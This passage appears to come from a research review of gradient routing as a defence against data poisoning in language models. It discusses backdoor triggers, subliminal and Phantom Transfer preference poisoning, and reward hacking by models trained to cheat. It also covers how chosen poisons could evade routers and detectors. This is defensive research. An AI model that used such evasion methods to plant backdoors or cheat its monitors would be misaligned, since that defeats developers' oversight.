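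The same rule held for two other behaviours. The researchers taught a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had minimal effect.

If a fixed number of documents is enough, an attacker can compensate for an effective router by submitting more of them. To have 250 documents routed as benign, the attacker would need about 500 if half got through and 2,500 if a tenth did. (This assumes that the documents the router catches don't weaken the lesson.)

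None of the three behaviours required the model to learn a new subject. Producing gibberish takes no knowledge, the half-trained model could presumably write some German before the attack, and Llama only had to stop refusing harmful questions. That last behaviour is the most dangerous of the three. It is also the hardest to get past a router in the form that Souly and colleagues tested, because those poisons paired harmful questions with harmful answers, which a router for the same subjects might well flag.

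Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud, who also led the work on gradient routing, led the original 2025 study. As Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to the trait.

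Gisler and colleagues' experiment closely parallels the weather reports. They asked teacher models to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as software updates and microscopes. Some teachers were told to love a particular animal, and others were given no such instruction. Another language model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. For eagles, the difference was 11 points. The effects were small for two other animals, and there was no clear effect for a third. The dolphin and eagle effects were about as large when the original sentences insulted those animals.

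Both sets of paraphrases had the same meaning, so a router that sorts by meaning would have treated them alike. The researchers did not compare embeddings, but encoders generally place faithful paraphrases close together.

Subliminal learning has appeared in many settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new fine-tuning tasks tested on a Qwen model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass even through the scores that one model gives another's answers, but it detected no transfer when the two models came from different base models.

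Dependence on a shared base model seriously limits an attacker who plants web pages before pretraining, because the base model they would need to match doesn't exist yet. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this dependence. An instruction to love owls adds a roughly constant vector to the teacher's internal activations, which slightly changes the numbers it writes, and a student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector. But the effect on the numbers is specific to each model. When the researchers steered an OLMo model towards a trait, it got worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

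Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect depended on context too. In one test, a Qwen model that normally mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers did so in 50% when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. Routed pretraining updates the kept parameters in full and uses no standing instructions, so the owl experiments provide little evidence about it.

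### Preferences that cross between models

Phantom Transfer is the most important exception to the shared-model limit. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion and to answer ordinary requests very briefly. They then removed any answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject or express a positive view of it. A typical remaining answer described an API, a standard way for programs to exchange data, as "a software intermediary".

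They then trained models from other families on about 20,000 answers from a Gemma teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan. When asked for favourites, Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Qwen3-14B 96% of the time, while models trained on clean answers never did. The researchers suspect that models learn the same faint associations between wording and subject during pretraining, but have not identified the features responsible.

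The researchers also tried to remove the poison with four filters that looked for unusual embeddings. GPT-4.1 Mini still named Reagan 64% to 82% of the time, compared with 78% when they removed a random tenth of the data instead. This result is the most direct evidence that text with a benign embedding can teach a chosen behaviour. A router that used similar embeddings would probably have trouble telling the poisoned answers from clean ones.

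However, the attack needed a large share of the training data to be poisoned. In the main experiments, all the training examples came from the biased teacher. In a test with mixed data, success depended on the share of poison rather than the number of examples, so 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In a conditional version of the attack, which made the models favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. A company that supplies a whole fine-tuning set could poison that large a share of it, but someone who edits web pages could not poison that much of a pretraining set.

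### How much the payload has to teach

A behaviour is usually a choice among things the model can already do, which takes very little information. Picking one favourite out of 30 public figures takes about five bits. A 500-token page that the model has not yet learned contains about 1,500 bits, at a typical three bits per token, and a hazardous subject fills many pages. Differences in wording that an encoder ignores can carry a few bits, but no published method comes close to carrying whole pages this way.

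Text that looks benign to the router can therefore teach hazardous knowledge mainly when the router classifies units much longer than the hazardous passage, or when the knowledge divides into harmless pieces that the model can combine. A router that checks short chunks should catch most other attempts, because text that teaches hazardous facts also states them.

The second condition is much easier to meet for behaviour. Only a few hundred documents with no hazardous content are enough to teach a model a simple triggered behaviour, and an attacker who controls much of a fine-tuning set can also instil preferences through text that looks ordinary. A router that looks for hazardous subjects offers little protection against either.

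## Where the lesson is stored when the router is fooled

A poison that is routed as benign and still teaches its lesson has met two of the four conditions. The third is that the kept parameters learn enough of the lesson for it to survive ablation. Absorption can prevent this. Once the removable parameters have specialised in a subject, they tend to take up most of what the model learns from further examples of it, including unlabelled ones.

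### How absorption works

Suppose a model predicts one feature of a Spanish story using two units, one kept and one removable:

prediction = 1 × k + 3 × r

Here k and r are the parameters, and 1 and 3 are the activations, which measure how strongly the story excites each unit. The correct value is 1, and the loss is ½ × (1 − prediction)². Each training step adds learning rate × error × activation to a parameter, where the error is 1 − prediction.

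Labelled Spanish stories come first and update only r. Suppose they have raised r to 0.3 while k is still 0, so the prediction is 0.9 and the error is 0.1. The router then misses a Spanish story and leaves it unlabelled, so both parameters update. With a learning rate of 0.01, k rises by 0.001 and r by 0.003. After multiplying by the activations, the change in r improves the prediction by 0.009 and the change in k by 0.001. Ablation therefore removes 90% of what the model learned from the missed story. The update also makes the removable unit slightly better at Spanish, so there is even less to learn from the next missed story.

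The error is small because the removable unit already predicts the story well, and most of the remaining improvement goes to that unit because the story activates it more strongly. If the removable unit had been switched off, the error would have been 1 and k would have risen by 0.01, ten times as much as it did.

Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives the same intuition in words. Storing a fact twice doesn't help a model if it can use the removable part whenever the fact is needed. Nardo adds that the removable part has to be large enough to hold the knowledge. A commenter on the post was sceptical and expected gradients to flow back through the removable parameters and teach the lesson to earlier layers. In SGTM this could happen only with missed examples, the ones that matter here, because a hazard label protects the kept parameters in every layer.

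### Gradient norms

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model they had trained on the Spanish and English stories with perfect labels. They gave it new stories without any masks, as if every story were unlabelled, and measured how strongly each one pulled on the two sets of parameters:

relative gradient norm = |gradient| / |parameters|

The kept set of parameters is far larger than the removable set, so dividing by the size of the parameters makes the two comparable. Spanish stories mainly updated the removable parameters and English stories mainly updated the kept ones. The removable parameters also received much larger updates from Spanish than from English.

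The result for the kept parameters is less reassuring. Their updates from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. If only size mattered, the kept parameters would learn almost as much from an unlabelled Spanish story as from an English one. Shilov and colleagues suspect that direction matters too, since a large update need not improve the model's Spanish, but they left this for later work. In exploratory experiments with reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation of gradient norms. The norms are suggestive, but the model's abilities after ablation are better evidence.

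### Leakage

To measure that, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve that converts a loss on Spanish into a number of Spanish tokens. They then trained SGTM models with a known share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, ablated them, and looked up their losses on the curve:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / Spanish tokens the router missed

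With 20% of the Spanish missed, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965 / 144 = 0.0067. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from missed text as it does from any other.

In the model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish missed. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every rate of missed data. The removable part was the same absolute size in every model, so it made up a smaller share of the larger models, yet they leaked less. This trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, and the largest model is tiny by current standards.

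The measured leakage may be too low. An ablated model can give Spanish words extremely small probabilities, which raises its loss even if it has forgotten little. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results by training one extra parameter for each token in the vocabulary. They left the correction out of the leakage measurements to simplify the comparison between model sizes. The effect on leakage is unknown, though even if the true leakage were five times the measured value, it would be no more than 0.1.

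### Half the labels missing

In the experiment with half of the labels missing, described earlier, Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. Their measure is the compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to reach this model's loss / training steps the ordinary model needed to reach its own final loss

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached a loss of 2.3 at step 6,000, another model with a loss of 2.3 has a compute ratio of 0.6. A lower ratio is better on a subject that the developer wants to remove.

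The earlier figures of 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering are compute ratios on the removed subjects. Filtering did worse because it treated all unlabelled text as general text, so the model learned the hazardous subjects from the unlabelled half. On general text, the ratios were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

A model's general language ability raises its compute ratio on every subject. In an experiment with children's stories on different topics, models that were never trained on a topic still had a compute ratio of 0.78 on it. Leakage is the cleaner measure of what a model learned from data the router missed, because every model on the leakage comparison curve was trained on all of the general data.

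Another experiment by Roland and colleagues shows that absorption needs some protected examples to get started. On the children's stories, they varied how often correctly labelled stories on the removable topics also updated the core. The compute ratio after ablation was 0.69 when these stories never updated the core and 0.89 when they always did, even though the right module was on and learning every time. This fits the toy model, where r took most of the later updates only because it had learned Spanish first, while k stayed fixed. It also suggests that absorption weakens as the share of unprotected examples grows.

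Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage with missing labels to absorption, but say that they have not verified this explanation directly.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

A high loss after ablation can also mean that the kept parameters hold the knowledge but the damaged network can't use it. Briefly retraining the model on the removed subject helps tell the two cases apart, since a model that still holds the knowledge should recover it much faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

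Besides the two filtered Wikipedia models described earlier, Shilov and colleagues retrained an SGTM model and an unlearned one on biology until they matched a model trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning applied to a finished model) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
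| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM's general performance was slightly worse than the filtered models', which might have slowed its recovery. To check this, the researchers compared it with less-trained filtered models that matched it on general text. SGTM at first recovered faster than the model filtered for biology alone, and then the two converged. Ablation had apparently hidden some of the biology without removing it, but most of it was absent.

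Other routing methods gave similar results. In the children's stories, fine-tuning on removed topics raised the compute ratio from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for an unlearning method, an almost complete recovery. Ghosal and colleagues switched off a NULLs model's neurons for the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned the model on part of the text. It relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them.

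These tests show that routing can remove knowledge about as thoroughly as never training on it. They are weaker evidence about missed examples, because GRAM's fine-tuning results come from runs with complete labels, and in the Harry Potter test the researchers put all seven books in the right cluster by hand. The Wikipedia model was trained on biology in articles classified under other subjects, so it is the best evidence that absorption survives fine-tuning.

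But the routing had mostly prevented that model from learning biology at all, even in its removable parameters. Before ablation, it was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, and after ablation this fell to 1%. A model with a larger removable part and fewer masks reached 70% before ablation and 12% after it, compared with 5% for filtering. A developer who wants a full version for authorised users has to accept the second result, in which the kept parameters learn more biology.

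### Routing in reinforcement learning

In an October 2026 paper, Ward and colleagues tested a monitor whose misses aren't always random. They added two small adapters to a finished model, one kept and one removable. When the monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, they updated only the removable adapter, and otherwise they updated both. In the arithmetic programming experiment described earlier, this reduced cheating of every kind almost to zero, although the monitor could detect only one of the three ways to cheat.

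They offer three possible reasons why undetected cheating teaches the kept adapter so little. First, a model that already earns its reward by detectable cheating is under little training pressure to discover other ways of cheating, so undetected cheating may rarely occur. Second, the removable adapter may already make undetected cheating so likely that an example of it produces only a small update. Third, the removable adapter may take a larger share of each update, which is absorption in the strict sense. The second and third reasons correspond to the two effects in the toy model. The first applies only in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data, so it gives no protection against poisoned documents.

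A supervised experiment rules out that first explanation because its training data was fixed. Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of AI agents doing coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a random fifth of those were labelled. They then instructed the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. After ablation, it never did. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with the same adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large.

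They also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks in which it could earn extra reward through a forbidden habit, such as adding the word "actually" to an answer. The monitor caught some forms of each habit and always missed others. Penalising flagged answers taught the model to use the forms the monitor missed. Routing followed by ablation greatly reduced both the forms it caught and the forms it missed.

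This protection failed in one variation. On an addition task, the researchers swapped the forms of cheating that the monitor could detect with those it couldn't, and the routed model then cheated about 60% of the time. Before training, the original monitor could detect roughly four-fifths of the cheating on this task, so the swapped one could probably detect only about a fifth. In a separate test, routing often still reduced cheating considerably when the monitor caught a random 10% of the cheating it could normally detect. The comparison is weak evidence that a systematic blind spot can do more harm than random misses. Ward and colleagues also note that routing fails if what the removable adapter learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to the undetected kind.

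How far the adapter's effect carries over seems to vary. The adapter from the arithmetic experiment raised cheating on a different set of programming problems from 11.5% to 39.6%, including a kind of cheating that had been impossible during training. Ablation lowered it to 9.9%. But when the researchers changed the prompts more, the adapter made little difference in four of five variants. An attacker could exploit this by choosing examples that the router misses and that are unlike anything the removable parameters have learned.

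### Unlabelled is not the same as benign

In most of these experiments, a missed example ran with the removable parameters on:

| Experiment | How the misses arose | Removable parameters during a miss |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM, Spanish stories | At random | On |
| SGTM, Wikipedia | Biology within articles on other subjects | On for 90% of those articles |
| GRAM, half the labels | At random | On |
| Coding agents | At random | On for 99% of the unlabelled records |
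| Toy tasks with a blind spot | By type of cheating | On for 80% of attempts |
| Memorization Sinks | Random wrong identifiers | About 30% on |

The low leakage figures come from the Spanish row. In the appendix to their paper, Shilov and colleagues tested a wide range of error rates for both missed Spanish and English wrongly labelled as Spanish. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering whenever the router missed any of it, and its advantage was especially large when the router caught 40% to 80%. But every missed Spanish story went into the unlabelled group. In every run, the group labelled benign consisted only of a fixed 10% of the real English stories.

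When a story is labelled benign, SGTM switches off the removable parameters, so training on the story can't change them. In the toy model, this is the case where k rises by 0.01 instead of 0.001. GRAM does much the same with text labelled as general.

Applying these rules to poisoned data is an inference, since none of these experiments used poisoned text. Some of them did include a few hazardous examples that were treated as benign. In the Wikipedia experiment, a random 10% of the non-biology articles went into the benign group, and some of those must have contained biology. The model was still worse at biology than the filtered models, but ordinary articles on other subjects contain little biology to learn.

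The coding experiment is similar. A random 1% of the unlabelled records updated only the kept adapter, with the removable one switched off. About 44% of the unlabelled records contained cheating, so roughly 0.4% of the unlabelled records were cheating records treated as benign. These did no visible harm, but the experiment had no comparison run without them, and an attacker might be able to supply more.

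*Memorization Sinks* comes closest to testing larger numbers of wrong labels. Its method is meant to switch on the same removable neurons each time a story is repeated. Ghosal and colleagues gave repetitions a random wrong identifier with a set probability. A wrong identifier left only about 30% of the story's usual removable neurons on. When 10% of the identifiers were wrong, the removable neurons still isolated what the model had memorised, but at 50%, isolation was clearly worse. Each story appeared 128 times, so at 10%, about 13 repetitions had a wrong identifier and 115 had the right one.

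This suggests that a few wrongly routed copies do little harm if many copies of the same text are routed correctly. But if every document in an attacker's poisoned set fools the router, no copies are routed correctly. The experiment also tested word-for-word memory of particular stories, which may behave differently from knowledge of a subject.

### Would chosen misses be absorbed?

If the router labels an attacker's chosen text benign, the removable parameters can't absorb the lesson, whatever the text contains. If the router leaves the text unlabelled, whether they absorb the lesson depends on how strongly the text activates them.

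If a peculiar Spanish story gives the removable unit in the toy model an activation of 0 instead of 3, the prediction is 0, the error is 1, and k rises by 0.01, as it would if the removable unit were off. With an activation of 1, the prediction is 0.3 and k rises by 0.007. A random miss resembles the labelled stories, so its activation would be close to 3.

Texts chosen to fool the router will probably still activate the removable parameters, at least when the payload is knowledge, because the router and the language model are different networks. The router might classify a Spanish story full of English names as English, but the model still has to predict Spanish words, and the parameters that encode Spanish will help it do so. An attacker can't easily avoid activating those parameters, since a text has to contain Spanish to teach a useful amount of it. This argument is weaker if the router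 uses the model's own activations, because a text that escapes such a router may also fail to activate the removable parameters.

Absorption offers almost no protection against a triggered behaviour. Specialising in virology gives the removable parameters no advantage in learning to follow an odd phrase with gibberish. They also make up only a few percent of the network in SGTM, so the kept parameters would presumably store most of the behaviour even if the document were unlabelled.

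### The arithmetic of a few chosen misses

A small number of such examples could matter a lot. In the Spanish experiment, the kept parameters learned as much from 144 million missed tokens as from 965,000 ordinary ones. If chosen misses labelled benign leak fully (a leakage of 1), 965,000 tokens of them would have the same effect. That is about 0.13% of the 718 million Spanish tokens, or roughly 2,800 stories out of two million.

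Mixing the two kinds gives

ordinary-token equivalent = 0.0067 × random misses + 1 × chosen misses

on the assumption that their effects simply add up. If 1% of the 144 million missed tokens were chosen misses, the total would be 0.0067 × 142.6 million + 1.44 million, or about 2.4 million. That 1% would raise what the kept parameters learn to two and a half times the original amount.

Leakage might rise even without an attacker. In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues put 25% of the English stories in the benign group and the rest in the unlabelled group. If missed Spanish stories were split in the same proportions, average leakage would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.0067, or about 0.26. A router that applied the benign label only with high confidence would leak less, because random misses are often borderline. An attacker would try to write texts that the router labels benign with high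 confidence.

A leakage of 1 means that routing protects against these examples no better than filtering with the same router. That is not catastrophic in itself, since 965,000 tokens is very little Spanish for a model that would otherwise see 718 million. To teach the model as much as 50 million ordinary tokens would, the attacker would need to choose 50 million tokens that the router labels benign but that still carry the lesson. That is far more than the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor.

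Leakage could also exceed 1. In the Spanish experiment, correctly labelled stories updated the table of word vectors, which survives ablation. Examples chosen to evade the router could therefore build on Spanish word vectors that a filtered model would lack. The effect could be larger in GRAM, because half of the correctly labelled virology batches also updated its core. In both designs, the parameters kept after ablation may already hold some relevant knowledge, which could make the attacker's examples easier to learn from.

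### One lesson under many identifiers

NULLs have a different weakness. An attacker can publish the same lesson under many identifiers, although rewording a text doesn't change its mask. A fact that appears in many sources keeps reaching the shared neurons, but it reaches each source's own neurons only when that source comes up.

To test which facts the shared neurons had learned in their Wikipedia model, Ghosal and colleagues used the truth ratio:

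truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers

They adjusted the probabilities for answer length. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, the ratio is 3, and anything above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They tested 200 facts found in only one article and 200 found in several. When they switched off an article's neurons, the ratio fell towards zero for most facts found only in that article but hardly changed for shared facts.

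If an attacker published a lesson under a thousand titles, switching off one title's neurons would presumably change just as little. A second problem is that when the researchers switched off a source, they activated the neurons of the source with the most similar embedding, which here would probably be another copy of the lesson.

The developer could cluster texts by meaning, as in the Harry Potter experiment, so that all the copies share one identifier. But then the content of a text would determine its mask again, and the attacker could try to move copies into other clusters. If the developer kept article titles as identifiers, they would have to find every copy and check whether the shared neurons had also learned the lesson.

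### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these experiments compares random misses with chosen ones. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues listed label errors that depend on the data as an open question. In October, Ward and colleagues listed the random choice of labelled examples as a limitation of their coding experiment, because realistic labelling errors depend on context.

The comparison would be fairly cheap to run on the small models that Shilov and colleagues used. It needs equal numbers of random and chosen misses, and each kind should be tested both unlabelled and labelled benign:

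| | Left unlabelled | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | Measured leakage of 0.005 to 0.02 | Not measured, probably near 1 |
| Chosen misses | Not measured, depends on resemblance to labelled examples | Not measured, probably near 1 |

A researcher could test this with harmless data by training a real classifier to recognise one topic in a collection of children's stories, then selecting the stories on that topic that it most confidently classifies as off-topic. These would be the chosen misses, and no text would need to be optimised to fool the classifier. The random misses would come from the same topic and have the same total number of tokens. All other stories on the topic would keep their correct labels, so that the removable parameters specialise equally well in every run.

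The chosen stories may teach less about the topic than typical ones, which would make routing look safer than it is. So the researcher should also train ordinary models on each kind of miss to measure how much it teaches without routing. Training another model on filtered data that still contains the same misses would show whether routing still has an advantage over filtering.

After ablation, the researcher would measure leakage on two sets of new stories, one typical of the topic and one resembling the chosen misses. They would then briefly fine-tune the model on the topic to see whether the kept parameters hold knowledge that ablation had only hidden. They would repeat the runs at several model sizes to test whether leakage from chosen misses also falls as models grow.

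If unlabelled chosen misses leak about as little as random ones, absorption works even for text that fools the router, and the main danger is text wrongly labelled benign. If they leak far more, leaving text unlabelled isn't enough to protect the kept parameters. Random misses labelled benign are worth testing first, because that test needs no search for unusual stories and would show how much of the low leakage depends on keeping the removable parameters on.

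## Detecting wrongly routed examples

Poisoned data that gets past the router and affects the model as the attacker intended still fails if the developer finds it before release. The router has to use little compute because it processes every document, but a later check can be slower, compare documents with one another, or wait until there are signs that the model has learned something it shouldn't have.

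A detector's detection rate is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless documents it flags. The detection rate may fall sharply against an attacker who knows the detector and writes poisoned documents to evade it.

### Rare poisons and false alarms

Suppose that 250 of 100 million training documents are poisons, and that a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Then

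hits = 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248

false alarms = 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 400,000. Most published tests use thousands or tens of thousands of examples, which is too few to measure a rate that low.

### Checking the text

The simplest check uses perplexity, which comes directly from the training loss:

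perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 per token and a perplexity of 5. Random tokens have a very high perplexity, so a perplexity check should catch the gibberish documents in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Perplexity filtering also catches crude attacks on embeddings. On one search collection, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues found that a perplexity filter easily separated HotFlip's passages from genuine documents but did poorly on passages optimised in embedding space. An attacker who knows about the filter can optimise passages for low perplexity as well, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did, or hide the lesson in ordinary prose, which already has normal perplexity.

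A search for near-duplicates or unusual word counts can also find a trigger that appears in hundreds of documents, because those documents share a phrase that is rare elsewhere. Draganov and colleagues compared word counts with those in a reference dataset and found every example with an inserted trigger word in a standard backdoor dataset. A language model judge also found them all, with a false alarm rate of 6%.

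Both methods failed on the Phantom Transfer poisons, which instil a preference through ordinary-looking answers. Word counts flagged 4% to 5% of them. A judge that was told the target and how the attack worked flagged 1% to 6%, about as many as the basic versions of the two methods flagged in clean data. Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better but was unreliable. It reduced how often GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78% to 24%, but for GPT-4.1 the rate only fell from 80% to 60%.

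A judge would probably be better at detecting hazardous knowledge, because a capable model that reads the whole page should notice a hazardous passage even if the page is mostly about something else. The attacker's best response would be to split the knowledge into pieces that are harmless on their own. Running a judge on 100 million documents is expensive, but a developer could run it on only the documents that a cheaper check has flagged.

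### Checking the embedding

Outlier filters flag embeddings that lie far from the rest or form a small, separate cluster. They did little against Phantom Transfer or images poisoned by gradient matching. An attacker who aims for the middle of a benign bucket also has no reason to produce an outlier.

A developer could also check how close each text lies to a bucket boundary. Ordinary router errors are often borderline, but an optimised attack may place a text unusually far from the boundary, so a suspiciously good fit is also a warning sign. Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, studied image hashes, where a network's outputs are rounded to +1 or −1. An ordinary image might have outputs of 0.8 and −0.7, which are 0.5 away from the rounded code in total. When an attacker optimises an image to match a chosen code, the outputs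 might be 0.99 and −0.99, only 0.02 away.

They combined this with two other tests, one flagging images whose codes were unusually far from those of their top search results, and the other flagging images whose outputs changed too much after slight blurring. At a 5% false alarm rate, the three tests together missed at most 1.3% of targeted attacks on four datasets. An attacker who optimised against all three reduced the detection rate to about 40%, but only about 45% of these attempts produced a working image. If the detector caught 40% of the working images, about 27% of attempts would have succeeded undetected, which is enough for a poisoner who can check drafts privately and discard the failures.

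Another option is to embed each document with a second encoder and see whether its nearest neighbours have the same route. A close parallel is Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, who studied a backdoor attack that changes only the labels of training images. They scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. For an attack on dog and cat photos, they measured how often a mislabelled image scored higher than a correctly labelled one:

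| Source of the embeddings | Mislabelled image scores higher |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 54.6% |
| Public encoder that never saw the labels | 96.7% |
| Same type of model trained on correct labels | 99.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The model trained on the poisoned labels had learned to fit the errors, so they did not stand out in its embeddings. This suggests checking routes with an encoder that was not used to choose them. A second encoder should catch most gibberish optimised against the first, since such text rarely works on other encoders, but it may make the same mistake as the first on a fluent page that mixes subjects.

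Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knew about and targeted their best detector, which compared each image with the average image of each class. That detector found only 1.4% of the wrong labels, while the cruder neighbour count found 58.5% of them. But after retraining, the backdoor still worked on 22% of triggered images with the neighbour count, compared with 24% with the best detector, a difference too small to be reliable with three training runs.

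Detection scores can also mislead a developer choosing between detectors. In the dog and cat test, a standard method called Confident Learning ranked mislabelled images above correct ones slightly more often than the class-average detector did. But after the same number of images were deleted and the model was retrained, the backdoor worked 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% with the class-average detector. The detection score reflects the ranking of every image, but only the top-ranked images are deleted, so a developer would do better to compare detectors by training small models on the data each one leaves.

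### GradSentry and the shape of a gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, looked for backdoors in fine-tuning data by examining the gradient that each example produces in the model's last layer. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure its strength along separate directions. The method takes the 16 largest singular values, s₁ to s₁₆, divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

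entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16

The result is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. For example, with two singular values, and ln 2 in place of ln 16, 9 and 1 give 0.47, and 5 and 5 give 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces a few established directions, whereas a poisoned example must also link a trigger to a new response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

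To save time, GradSentry uses only an eighth of the matrix's rows and an eighth of its columns. It plots the scores for the whole dataset and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the clean peak and the poisoned one. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each, and four kinds of trigger, including a Biblical writing style. In each of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, 10% of the examples were poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned example, and models trained on the remaining data never showed the backdoor behaviour. It also found every poisoned example in tests where the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%.

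False alarms varied much more. On one dataset, more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean. When the researchers removed all the poisons, GradSentry still flagged 10.6% of that dataset, but only 0.06% to 0.6% of the other three. Even the lowest of these rates would give about 60,000 false alarms in 100 million documents.

Zhao and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the method and added ordinary sentences to each question. The attacker also put the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text, to make the poisoned example's gradient look more like a clean one. GradSentry still found every poisoned example. The researchers explain that the malicious ending, an invitation to click a link, dominated the gradient whatever came before it.

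That result is encouraging, but every attack used the same ending, and the informed attacker never searched directly for low-entropy text. Zhao and colleagues describe that stronger attack and leave it for future work. It would be difficult because the attacker would have to search over discrete words while keeping the backdoor effective.

GradSentry addresses triggered behaviours in fine-tuning, not hazardous knowledge in pretraining. A page that teaches virology may not link a trigger to an unrelated response, so there is no reason to expect its gradient to have high entropy. The automatic threshold would also be hard to use in pretraining, since 250 poisons among 100 million documents would not form a visible peak. The fallback threshold of 0.7 may not suit every model, because the best thresholds ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 across the models tested.

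### Poisons optimised to pass

In a simpler setting, researchers have built the chance of detection directly into the attack. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, poisoned models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker chooses data points to maximise

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

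The attacker ignores detection when α is 1 and keeps the poisons closer to the clean data when α is lower. The attacker knows the training data and the type of model but not which defence the developer uses.

The three defences tested included TRIM, which searches for the subset of points that a model can fit best and discards the rest, and SEVER, which looks for unusual gradients. With α at 0.1, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it was with no defence. This can happen with TRIM when the poisons lie close to the true line, because it may keep them and discard genuine points that are noisy.

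Stealthy poisons each do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. These experiments used linear models and ordinary neural networks on tables of numbers, where an attacker can adjust every value smoothly, so the attack would be harder to carry out in text. They still show that a detector's success against ordinary poisons is weak evidence that it will catch poisons designed to look normal. This also applies to detectors based on gradients.

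### The push on removable parameters

Routed training allows a gradient check that ordinary training doesn't. The developer can take a text that the router classified as benign, switch on the removable parameters, and measure how much training on the text would change them. If the change would be large, the text probably teaches something those parameters specialise in.

In the toy model of absorption, the Spanish story excited the kept unit with an activation of 1 and the removable unit with an activation of 3. The prediction error was 0.1, so the gradients have sizes 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose an English story has activations of 3 and 0.2 and an error of 0.5:

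| Story | Push on kept parameter | Push on removable parameter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, routed as benign | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| English | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The ratio separates the stories better than the gradient on the removable parameter alone does, because all the gradients shrink once the removable parameters have learned to predict most Spanish stories with little error.

This check suits routed training because it measures what the model would learn from a text, not how the router classifies it. Even a Spanish story full of English names should produce a gradient on the removable parameters. Padding also helps the attacker less, because each token adds its own term to the gradient. Padding still increases the gradient on the kept parameters and so lowers the ratio, which is a reason to check long pages in chunks.

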